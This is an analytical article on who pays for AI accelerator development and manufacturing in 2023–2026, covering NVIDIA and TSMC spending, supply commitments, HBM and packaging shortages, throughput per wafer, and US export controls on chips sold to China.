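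On 17 November 2026, NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and operating expenses of $9.2 billion. If R&D made up 84% of operating expenses, as it did in the previous quarter, it came to about $7.7 billion. For the quarter ending in January 2027, NVIDIA expects revenue of about $130 billion and operating expenses of $11 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That would bring R&D for all of fiscal 2027 to about $30 billion, or 7% of revenue.

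Only part of this money goes toward making accelerators faster. NVIDIA also develops network equipment, conventional processors, gaming cards, AI models and software for self-driving cars, and it doesn't break down its R&D spending among them. By October 2026 the company had also committed to spend $102 billion on cloud services and data-centre leases, up from $74 billion three months earlier. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), this capacity is for R&D ranging from designing and testing chips to developing AI models. The contracts run for years and become expenses only as NVIDIA uses the capacity, so the $102 billion can't be added directly to the R&D figures in the table.

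NVIDIA's shareholders have been taking money out of the company on balance. In the nine months to October 2026, NVIDIA paid them about $73 billion in dividends and share repurchases, roughly three and a half times its R&D spending. They bear one research cost directly, because NVIDIA pays its staff partly in new shares, which dilute existing ones. These shares cost $4.0 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, but NVIDIA bought back $39.0 billion of its shares in the same six months, so the total number of shares still fell.

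### TSMC's research and capital spending

TSMC spends heavily on R&D, to develop new processes, and on capital expenditure (capex), to build and equip fabs. The 2026 figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), with revenue estimated by applying TSMC's growth forecast to its 2025 revenue.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Capex ($ billion) |
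|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 69.3 | 54.4% | 30.4 |
| 2024 | 90.1 | 56.1% | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 122.4 | 59.9% | 40.9 |
| 2026 | about 176 (forecast) | 66.4% (third quarter) | 60–64 (budget) |

TSMC spends much less on R&D than on capex. R&D cost it about $5.9 billion in 2023 (8% of revenue) and $6.4 billion in 2024 (7%). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was about $46.8 billion and the operating margin was 58.7%, 7.7 percentage points below the gross margin. That gap covers R&D, administration and sales, so R&D can't have been much more than $3.6 billion, compared with about $15.5 billion for a quarter of the 2026 capex budget.

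TSMC can pay for all of this from sales. Its operating profit in the third quarter was about $27 billion, well above a quarter's capex, even after deducting depreciation on machines it had already paid for. It plans to spend more on capex from 2026 to 2028 than the roughly $101 billion it spent in the previous three years, and the 2026 budget alone is about 60% of that total.

### Money for better chips and money for more chips

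One way to separate spending on better chips from spending on more chips is to ask which costs would fall if customers bought half as many accelerators. NVIDIA would still need to design Rubin, and TSMC would still need to develop its 3-nanometre process, so those costs pay for better chips. But TSMC would need far fewer fabs and machines, so most of its capex pays for more chips.

In January 2026, when TSMC's capex budget for the year was still $52–56 billion, the company planned to put 70–80% into advanced processes, about 10% into specialty processes, and 10–20% into advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. If the same shares apply to the midpoint of the current budget, advanced processes receive $43–50 billion and the category that includes packaging receives $6–12 billion.

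These categories don't cleanly separate spending on better chips from spending on more chips. TSMC's advanced-process capex includes both the first production line for a new process, which makes better chips possible, and later identical lines, which only add volume. Similarly, a new CoWoS packaging line may produce larger packages, with more dies in each accelerator, or more packages of the existing size. Ordinary production also helps improve the process, because engineers use the defects they find on customers' wafers to raise its yield.

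Capex also pays for research at equipment makers. ASML spent about €4.3 billion on R&D in 2024, or 15% of its sales. Applied Materials, an American maker of machines that deposit and etch layers on wafers, spent about 12%. If $40 billion of TSMC's 2026 capex goes to companies that spend similar shares of their sales on R&D, about $5–6 billion of it would pay for their research, close to what TSMC spent on its own R&D in 2024.

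R&D made up 18% of TSMC's combined R&D and capex in 2024. The share spent on better chips must be higher, since it should also include pilot lines, first production lines and the research costs included in the prices of the machines TSMC buys. TSMC's published figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

### Where an accelerator's price goes

According to its accounts for the six months to July 2026, NVIDIA spent about $25 of every $100 in revenue on product costs, most of which went to suppliers. It spent $7.50 on R&D and $1.50 on sales and administration, leaving $66 in operating profit. At the tax rate NVIDIA reported for the period, about $11 of that profit goes to governments.

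For the accelerator alone, rather than an average over all products, Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 at $37,000 and, in a separate estimate, its production cost at about $6,400. Memory is the largest item in that estimate, at roughly $2,900.

| Recipient | Estimated amount per B200 | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, before R&D and other operating costs | $30,600 | 83% |
| HBM makers | $2,900 | 8% |
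| TSMC and all other suppliers | $3,500 | 9% |

Neither NVIDIA nor its suppliers publish these amounts, and large customers negotiate their own prices. At a price of $30,000 instead of $37,000, NVIDIA's share would still be 79%. Its company-wide margin is lower because it also sells complete racks, which include lower-margin parts.

The breakdown also roughly shows how much each sale contributes to research. NVIDIA spent 8.6% of its revenue on R&D in fiscal 2026, which would be about $3,200 of the B200's price. Even if TSMC received the whole $3,500 in the last row and spent 7% of it on R&D, only about $250 would go towards new processes. A B200 buyer therefore pays at least ten times as much towards NVIDIA's designs as towards TSMC's processes. TSMC can fund new processes with such small contributions because it collects them from every chip it makes, including phone and PC processors.

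### How today's purchases pay for the next generation

NVIDIA has to pay its engineers years before the chip they are working on goes on sale, so the money comes from buyers of earlier chips. Epoch AI estimates that customers bought about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (H100s with more memory) in 2024. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 each, they paid about $67 billion. NVIDIA spent 9.9% of its revenue on R&D in fiscal 2025, which covers nearly the same period, so those sales contributed about $6.6 billion to R&D, or $2,500 per accelerator. NVIDIA had already announced Blackwell by March 2024, so much of the work these buyers funded must have gone into Blackwell and Rubin, which would reduce the value of the chips they had just bought.

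In the three fiscal years before Rubin went on sale, NVIDIA spent $40 billion on R&D for all its products. The Rubin platform, which includes processors and network equipment as well as GPUs, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At NVIDIA's average gross margin, that is about $15 billion of gross profit. At this rate, Rubin's gross profit would cover those three years of R&D in eight months.

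NVIDIA also orders parts for future generations while it is still selling the current one. In November 2025, it was placing orders partly to "support future architecture ramps", according to a copy of its financial commentary on Boardroom Alpha. Some customers contribute engineering knowledge as well as money. NVIDIA says it works with Anthropic to suit its future designs to Anthropic's models.

### The cloud companies' capex and their own chips

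After the companies reported first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the combined 2026 capex plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. NVIDIA's R&D spending for roughly the same year is about $30 billion, or 4% of that. The two sums differ so much because NVIDIA pays to design a chip once, however many copies it sells, while each cloud company has to buy every accelerator it uses. The $725 billion also includes buildings, power equipment and non-AI computers.

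About a third of this spending may go to NVIDIA. It sold $60.1 billion of products to the largest cloud companies in the quarter to October 2026, an annual rate of $240 billion, although it may count more than these four companies in that category. Smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other customers brought in another $47.5 billion of data-centre revenue, almost triple the figure a year earlier.

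Cloud companies also pay for better accelerators by developing their own. Their accounts don't separate the cost of chip design from other R&D, but using their own chips can save them billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Google spent about $7.9 billion on its TPUs in 2024. Those chips had the combined throughput of about 730,000 H100s, which would have cost $18.2 billion.

The difference is about $10 billion, while NVIDIA spent $12.9 billion on all its R&D in fiscal 2025. Google could therefore have paid for a very large design programme out of one year's savings. The comparison somewhat overstates those savings, because it uses peak throughput and assumes Google would otherwise have paid NVIDIA's full price.

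The saving per chip is larger on newer TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e, from 2024, cost about $4,100 and had 93% of the throughput of an H100 priced six times as high. It also estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 cost $4,000 a chip, and is relatively confident that more than 2 million shipped over 2024 and 2025, for a total of over $8 billion.

NVIDIA's high margins therefore fund improvements by its own engineers and give its largest customers a reason to hire engineers of their own. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive and finance chief, whether the company would accept lower margins to protect its market share from these chips. Tom's Hardware reports that she avoided the question.

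### Memory makers, packaging firms and NVIDIA's purchase commitments

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron pay to develop HBM and recover the cost through its price. Micron, the smallest of the three by output, spent about $3.8 billion on R&D and $13.8 billion on capex in its fiscal year 2025. Both figures cover all its products, so PC, phone and server buyers also help cover these costs.

Since late 2025, NVIDIA has taken on much more of the risk of expanding supply by making purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy components and manufacturing capacity in the future. The January figure below comes from Fortune (2026), and the later ones come from Tom's Hardware.

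| End of | NVIDIA's supply commitments ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 |
| April 2026 | 119 |
| July 2026 | 279 |
| October 2026 | 390 |

NVIDIA attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year contracts for memory. It expects to pay $69 billion of the total by January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and the remaining $26 billion later.

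A buyer's commitment, even without cash, lets a supplier borrow more cheaply to build a factory and worry less that it will stand empty. Intel's advance orders for EUV machines in 2012 gave ASML similar reassurance.

Buyers sometimes also pay suppliers in advance. South Korean media reported in late 2023 that NVIDIA had advanced SK hynix and Micron between 700 billion and 1 trillion won each, about $540–770 million, to secure HBM. In November 2026 Kress said that NVIDIA could offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster.

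NVIDIA also made agreements that month with companies further along the supply chain. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports a deal of almost $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor and billions more for expansion at its Taiwanese rival SPIL. Kinsus, which makes the substrates under the chips, is to increase the capacity it reserves for NVIDIA more than 3.5-fold.

Most of this money pays for higher volume, but some of it probably also pays for better chips, since a memory maker with a long contract can afford to develop faster memory. Rubin's reduced bandwidth shows how much NVIDIA needs faster memory.

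### Government support

The largest American subsidy to TSMC is an award under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department finalised up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for TSMC's fabs in Arizona, where the company then planned to invest more than $65 billion. The grants cover about a tenth of that investment, and TSMC receives them in stages as it meets construction and production targets.

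The three HBM makers also won awards of up to about $6.2 billion (Micron), $4.7 billion (Samsung) and $458 million (SK hynix). With TSMC's, these grants total about $18 billion over several years, less than a third of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026. The grants mostly influence where companies build fabs. TSMC had developed the processes for its Arizona fabs in Taiwan, and would otherwise have made the same chips there.

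In addition to the grants, the United States gives companies that build chip factories there a tax credit, which Congress raised from 25% of the cost to 35% in 2025. Japan has offered TSMC and its partners up to about ¥1.2 trillion for two factories, and Germany has offered €5 billion for one. The German factory and the first Japanese one use older processes that don't make leading accelerators.

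Taiwan's support is smaller but more closely tied to better chips. Since 2023, companies at the leading edge have been able to deduct 25% of their R&D spending and 5% of their spending on advanced production machines from their Taiwanese tax bill. If all of TSMC's 2024 R&D had qualified, the research credit would have been worth about $1.6 billion. A cap on total credits may have reduced that.

Governments also collect a large amount of tax from the industry. NVIDIA's income tax expense was $23.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, about three and a half times the maximum grant to TSMC.

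### Do AI buyers pay for nearly everything?

Data-centre customers now pay for NVIDIA's chip designs. At the company's average margin, data-centre sales produced about $80 billion of gross profit in the quarter to October 2026, ten times the estimated R&D bill. NVIDIA could easily fund its R&D without the $8.2 billion of revenue from gaming, workstations and other products outside the data centre.

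The case is weaker for TSMC's processes. TSMC said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, while phones brought in 29%. Phone and PC makers also used the 3-nanometre family for years before Rubin did, so they paid for much of its early production and learning.

But AI's share is rising. If phone makers don't use A16, AI buyers will have to fund a much larger part of its introduction than they did for earlier nodes.

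Phone and PC buyers also pay indirectly. Memory makers have moved production towards HBM for AI accelerators, and the prices of ordinary memory rose sharply from late 2025. The extra money goes first to memory makers' profits, and only the part they spend on research improves HBM.

Another objection is that AI buyers aren't always spending money they have earned from AI. The largest cloud companies can draw on profits from advertising, online shopping and office software. AI laboratories depend heavily on investors, including NVIDIA. In November 2025 NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity that runs on NVIDIA's chips from Microsoft.

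NVIDIA bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the first half of fiscal 2027, equal to 24% of its revenue in the period. The share of revenue that began as NVIDIA's own money must be considerably lower, since not every company it invests in buys its chips, and those that do have other expenses. NVIDIA also borrowed $24.9 billion in those six months. It didn't need this money for R&D, because its operations brought in $69.9 billion after capital spending and R&D.

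Outside lenders and investors are also becoming more important. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The plans still depended on final agreements.

Company accounts from the past three years suggest that accelerator buyers pay for chip design through prices, while other chip buyers share the cost of new manufacturing processes. Taxpayers contribute little by comparison. Shareholders carry most of the risk. In NVIDIA's fiscal 2023, for example, revenue was flat after demand for gaming cards fell, but R&D spending rose by 39% and earnings per share fell by 55%.

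The split between buyers and shareholders can also change from quarter to quarter. NVIDIA is currently absorbing higher component costs to honour orders at the agreed prices, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. On $130 billion of revenue, that drop would cost its shareholders about $4 billion. NVIDIA plans new prices for fiscal 2028, which would pass some of the cost on to customers.

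### Who would lose if demand fell

NVIDIA's purchase commitments leave it heavily exposed if sales fall below its forecast. In November it forecast revenue growth of about 75% for fiscal 2028, which implies revenue of about $740 billion. At the 72–73% gross margin it expects, those sales would cost it about $200–208 billion. It has already committed to $203 billion of purchases for that year, roughly the full cost of meeting the forecast.

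If revenue stayed at the fiscal 2027 level of about $424 billion, NVIDIA would need only about $117 billion of supplies. It would have to store, resell or cancel the other $86 billion. Parts lose value quickly, but some of the memory could go into later products, and suppliers might agree to delay deliveries. Even losing the full $86 billion would take less than a third of the operating profit NVIDIA is likely to make in fiscal 2027.

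A smaller loss of this kind happened in April 2025, when the US government began to require licences to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer expected to use. That was more than the $4.0 billion it spent on R&D in the same quarter, according to comparison figures in a later quarterly report (NVIDIA, 2026).

NVIDIA has also promised to pay if some of its partners can't. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. OpenAI will lease nine buildings there, with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, for 20 years. ABC Color reports that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, starting in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. NVIDIA hasn't had to pay on any of its guarantees yet. Customers also owed NVIDIA $63 billion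 in July 2026, up from $38 billion in January.

If demand fell short, TSMC couldn't cancel the machines it had already installed. It depreciates most equipment over about five years, so $62 billion of capital spending adds roughly $12 billion a year to its costs whether or not the fabs are busy. NVIDIA's commitments protect TSMC and the memory makers from part of this risk, but only if NVIDIA keeps to the contracts. The cloud companies and their lenders would hold accelerators that earned less rent than planned, while newer and more efficient ones were still coming to market. Governments would have paid part of the cost of the underused fabs.

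NVIDIA's design work would probably survive a severe fall in revenue. Its operating expenses for fiscal 2027 are likely to be about $36 billion. At its current margin, it could cover them with revenue of about $51 billion, 88% less than it expects this year. Large write-offs would increase the revenue it needed, and shareholders might demand cuts long before revenue fell that far. TSMC could also afford to continue its research, but it would have little reason to equip fabs for a new process while its existing fabs were underused.

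## 2023 to 2026: how better chips differ from more chips

Buying more chips and designing better ones both add compute, but different companies make these decisions, often years apart. A developer with enough money can order more accelerators at any time, although delivery may take a while. But no developer could have bought a Rubin GPU in 2024, because NVIDIA hadn't started selling it.

### Lead times

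NVIDIA decides what its next accelerator will do, and TSMC decides which manufacturing process will be ready for it. Large buyers can influence a design, as Anthropic does, or commission their own chips, as Google does. Either way, the chip reaches data centres years after these decisions.

GPU design times are poorly documented. Huang said only that the V100 had taken several years. NVIDIA announced Feynman in March 2025 for release in 2028, so at least three years should pass between the plan and the product. NVIDIA still releases a new architecture about every two years, which means it must work on several generations at once.

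Manufacturing times are clearer. Wei said on TSMC's April 2026 earnings call how long it takes to build a fab and then raise its output, and on the July call how long a new process such as A14 takes in total. The electricity figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits on AI training to 2030.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build a fab | 2–3 years |
| Raise a new fab's output | 1–2 more years |
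| Develop a process, build capacity and raise output | 5–7 years |
| Add a large new power supply | 3–5 years |

Making more chips on an existing process takes three to five years if it requires a new fab, and a new process takes about two years longer. The steps overlap. For example, TSMC has already begun preparing capacity for A14, according to 张, although trial production won't start until 2027. NVIDIA may then wait before using the process, as it did with N3.

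A chip can improve without a new manufacturing process. NVIDIA improved the M40 and the B300 through design alone, but such gains are hard to repeat.

### Steps in performance, and who benefits

Peak throughput per chip rises in steps, when a new generation goes on sale. A developer who needed more compute in 2023 had to buy more H100s, run them longer or use them more efficiently. Purchases can be almost any size, so the number of chips can grow much more smoothly than peak throughput per chip. The world's average throughput per chip also rises fairly smoothly, because customers take many months to adopt each generation.

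A better design helps everyone who buys it. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion a year on accelerators. If one doubles its spending and prices stay the same, it gets twice as much new compute, while its rival gets the same amount as before. If a new generation offers 1.7 times the throughput per dollar, as the B200 did over the H100 going by Epoch AI's price figures, both developers get 1.7 times as much. Neither gains on the other, so a developer that wants to lead still has a reason to spend more.

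The benefit is uneven in practice. NVIDIA can keep part of it by raising prices, customers with early orders get the first deliveries, and export controls exclude some buyers.

### Power and space

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. A 100-megawatt data centre could therefore run about 59,000 H100s, with a combined peak 16-bit throughput of 58,000 PFLOP/s. Doubling the number of H100s would take another 100 megawatts and roughly twice the space.

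Replacing the H100s with Rubins would avoid the second data centre but wouldn't double 16-bit throughput. If Rubin draws the reported 2,300 watts and has the same proportional overhead, the site could run about 18,000 of them. Their combined 16-bit peak would be only 23% higher than the H100s', while their 8-bit peak would be 2.7 times as high. They would also need less floor space, since there would be fewer than a third as many. But the GPUs in one 72-GPU rack would draw about 166 kilowatts, so a building designed for air-cooled servers might need new cooling and wiring.

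Better chips matter most for power when compute grows a great deal. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed about 27 megawatts. If the run lasted three times as long but used the same chips in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need

27 megawatts × 5,000 / 3 = 45 gigawatts

which is the very top of Epoch AI's range for what one developer could gather across the United States by 2030. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient and the move to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, which would reduce the requirement to about 6 gigawatts. Rubin already provides much of that eightfold gain. At 2,300 watts, it does 5.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100 does in 16 bits.

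### How both depend on fabs

Making more accelerators requires more wafers, more packaging and more HBM. Doubling H100 production, for example, takes twice as many good dies, packages and HBM stacks. A shortage of any one of these limits the number of finished accelerators.

Better accelerators usually depend on a new manufacturing process and on getting a share of its first capacity. TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because production engineers need to work closely with the company's researchers. N2 production therefore began in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and phone makers and AI chip designers both want wafers from those fabs.

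AI chip designers that wait for a process to mature still have to compete for its wafers. TSMC uses N3, Rubin's process, for phone chips, car chips and some HBM base dies too. An AI accelerator can therefore need N3 wafers for its memory as well as its processor.

Newer and older accelerators also compete for equipment. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production, which adds capacity for Rubin but reduces it for Blackwell and the H200, which use processes in the 5-nanometre family.

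### Shortages from 2023 to 2026

The first severe shortage was in packaging. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said TSMC could meet about 80% of demand for CoWoS packaging and expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. But on TSMC's October 2025 call, management said that both wafers and packaging for AI were tight and that it would still be trying to narrow the CoWoS gap in 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript and summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

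HBM ran short at the same time. Epoch AI named packaging and HBM as the two limits on accelerator production in 2024. That May, SK hynix said it had already sold nearly all the HBM it would make in 2025.

By April 2026 wafers were scarce as well. An analyst told Wei that TSMC's customers were all calling wafers their biggest constraint, and Wei said he expected supply to remain very tight. In July he said a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging because TSMC could sell more wafers if another company packaged some of the dies. In October he said TSMC still couldn't fully meet CoWoS demand despite large expansions every year, as 张 also reports. Exame (2026) reports management's view that demand for AI chips remained far above supply.

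TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a planned size. It has made an exception for N3, with four new fabs due to start production by the end of 2028.

| N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC completed the Arizona building by April 2026 and was installing equipment in October, slightly ahead of schedule. It added the second Tainan fab to its plans that month. If output takes one to two years to build up, the two fabs opening in 2027 may not reach full production until 2028 or 2029. TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

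TSMC uses customers' forecasts in these plans but doesn't simply add them up. Wei said in July that every customer told him the truth about its needs, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Several AI companies may each expect to win the same market, and a fab built to supply them all would have unused capacity. TSMC therefore checks how quickly its customers are building data centres, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

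### What extra money buys when supply is fixed

Suppose suppliers can make enough parts for 5 million accelerators next year, and buyers have budgeted $150 billion for them, an average of $30,000 each. If buyers raise their budgets to $180 billion and suppliers can't make more, the average price rises to $36,000. Buyers still get 5 million accelerators, and the extra $30 billion goes to sellers.

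One buyer can still get more compute by outbidding another, but this can't increase the total. If sellers hold prices down, they have to ration chips, and customers wait longer or receive only part of their orders.

Both responses have occurred since 2025. Memory makers raised prices sharply. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of one company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%. He said TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive it. TSMC also says it doesn't favour particular customers when capacity is tight.

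TSMC can increase supply somewhat without new fabs by converting tools, moving production between processes and getting more wafers from existing machines. High spending also gives suppliers the money and incentive to build fabs, as TSMC is now doing for N3. But those fabs will add little before 2027, so much of any sudden increase in spending first leads to higher prices or longer queues.

A better design can add compute sooner if it gets more arithmetic from each wafer. Doubling an accelerator's throughput by using twice as many dies doesn't help. In the example, suppliers could then make only 2.5 million accelerators from the same silicon, so total throughput wouldn't change.

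### Throughput per wafer

When wafers limit production, the total peak throughput that TSMC's customers can add is

wafers × good dies per wafer / dies per accelerator × peak throughput per accelerator

Assume that a wafer yields 60 good large dies. It can supply 60 H100s, which have one processor die each, or 30 Rubins, which have two. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100s provide

60 × 0.989 ≈ 59 PFLOP/s

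and the Rubins provide

30 × 4 = 120 PFLOP/s

The gain is twofold, half the fourfold gain per accelerator. It would take two wafers of H100s to match one wafer of Rubins.

| From 60 good dies | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| FP32, ordinary cores (PFLOP/s) | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| FP16, dense (PFLOP/s) | 59 | 120 | 2.0 |
| FP8, dense (PFLOP/s) | 119 | 525 | 4.4 |
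| HBM capacity (terabytes) | 4.8 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Rated power (kilowatts) | 42 | 69 | 1.6 |

The assumed 60 good dies per wafer is optimistic. Only about 63 dies of the H100's size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so 95% of them would have to work well enough to sell. The twofold ratio holds for other numbers of good dies as long as both chips have the same yield. If a wafer gave only 45 good Rubin dies but still 60 good H100 dies, it would supply 22 complete Rubin accelerators with a combined 88 PFLOP/s, and the gain would fall to about 1.5-fold.

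The example also treats an N3 wafer as equivalent to one from the H100's older 4N process, although N3 wafers cost more and TSMC can't move all its older capacity to N3. Rubin's package contains other chips besides its two compute dies, and its systems need host processors and network chips that take up wafers too. The example leaves out utilisation and memory bandwidth.

Memory and power may run out before wafers do. The Rubins from one wafer use 1.8 times as much HBM and 1.6 times as much power as the H100s from one wafer. The gain in peak throughput from the H100 to Rubin is therefore very different per wafer, per gigabyte of HBM and per watt.

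| Scarce input | FP16 gain per unit of input | FP8 gain per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| Large processor dies | 2.0× | 4.4× |
| Rated power | 1.23× | 2.7× |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 1.12× | 2.5× |

The move to Rubin adds only 12% more 16-bit throughput per gigabyte of HBM, so it does little to relieve an HBM shortage for a developer who needs only more 16-bit arithmetic, though it helps considerably with 8-bit arithmetic. A developer might also value the extra memory itself, since a GPU with more memory can hold a larger model.

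### Huawei's clusters

Huawei has tested whether many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones. Its Ascend 910C is the best AI chip made in China, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and is only slightly less powerful than NVIDIA's H200. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system. In 2025, SemiAnalysis compared that system with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s.

| System | Accelerators | Dense 16-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | Power relative to NVIDIA's rack |
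|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 300 | 3.9× |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 | 1× |

Huawei's system used more than five times as many accelerators to reach about 1.7 times the throughput, and it used about 2.3 times as much power per unit of peak throughput. That may be acceptable for a company with plenty of electricity and no access to NVIDIA's best chips. A 72-GPU Rubin rack has since almost matched the Huawei system's throughput, with 288 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

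Linking more chips also makes a training run harder to organise. The chips have to exchange more data, and each one does a smaller part of each calculation unless the developer feeds the model more text at each step. Epoch AI notes that beyond a critical amount of text per step, adding more helps less and less. It expected this to limit training only above about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, far more than today's runs use, so power and chip supply are more immediate problems.

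Chip supply is the harder problem for Huawei. Chinese companies like Huawei had production capacity equal to only 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that the figure will fall to 2.2% in 2027. Huawei can offset weaker chips in one cluster by using five times as many, but doing so across a whole country would require making far more chips, each of which uses scarce silicon and memory.

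Better chips can't fully replace more chips either. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured for the period since 2018, throughput per chip takes a little over four years to grow as much as frontier training compute grows in one year. A developer that bought the same number of accelerators every generation would soon fall behind.

### What US export controls restrict

American export controls mainly restrict the quality of the chips that China can buy. They score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

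TPP = dense peak in TFLOP/s × bits per number

The H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100, 1,979 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit peak gives the same TPP, because throughput halves when the bit length doubles. If a chip's formats give different scores, its TPP is the highest of them.

The first rules, from October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The second condition made it harder to build large clusters from the chips that remained legal. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processors. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and used software to make up for their slower connections. The United States banned both chips in 2023.

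By January 2025 the rules no longer depended on connection speed, and they also covered less powerful chips with a high TPP per square millimetre of die. NVIDIA's H20 was just below the limits. Its TPP was about 2,370, against a threshold of 2,400. It used the same large die as the H100, so its density was about 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these rules opened a 23.6-fold gap between the B300 and the best NVIDIA chip that China could buy. Allowing H200 sales would cut the gap to 3.54-fold. The table adds Rubin, which came out after the period their data cover.

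| Accelerator | TPP (approximate) | B300's advantage | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 23.6× | 59× |
| H200 | 15,800 | 3.54× | 8.8× |
| B300 | 56,000 | – | 2.5× |
| Rubin | 140,000 | – | – |

A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. The gap between the H200 and NVIDIA's best product more than doubled when Rubin went on sale, even though the rules hadn't changed.

These gaps are smaller for some kinds of work. The B300's TPP comes from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B300 with a peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s is only 2.3 times as fast as an H200. TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from memory, half as much as the B300, so it is much closer to the B300 at generating a chatbot's answers than the 23.6-fold gap in TPP suggests.

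The gap is also smaller per dollar. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A Chinese company using H20s instead of B300s would therefore pay about five times as much for the same TPP, plus the cost of the extra electricity and networking.

The MIT estimates assume that no other company sells comparable chips. Huawei's 910C weakens that assumption. Its 16-bit peak of about 0.78 PFLOP/s gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500, so the B300's TPP is only about 4.5 times as high. For companies that could get enough 910Cs, the H20 limit was much less restrictive than the 23.6-fold gap implies.

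Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls will preserve a gap for long. They point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but couldn't stop rivals from acquiring the technology. Under the forecast for Chinese production, the gap in total supply could still widen in the next few years. Both predictions could be right, since learning to design a good chip is different from making millions of them.

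### H200 sales to China in 2026

US policy on H200 sales to China changed much faster than the supply of chips. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of refusal with a review of each licence application.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting the chips. Exports couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

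By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. NVIDIA hadn't delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One source said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to depend less on American technology.

Some chips did arrive later. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At 60 good dies per wafer, those 600,000 chips took about 10,000 wafers to make. Running them would take about a gigawatt of power, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the H100.

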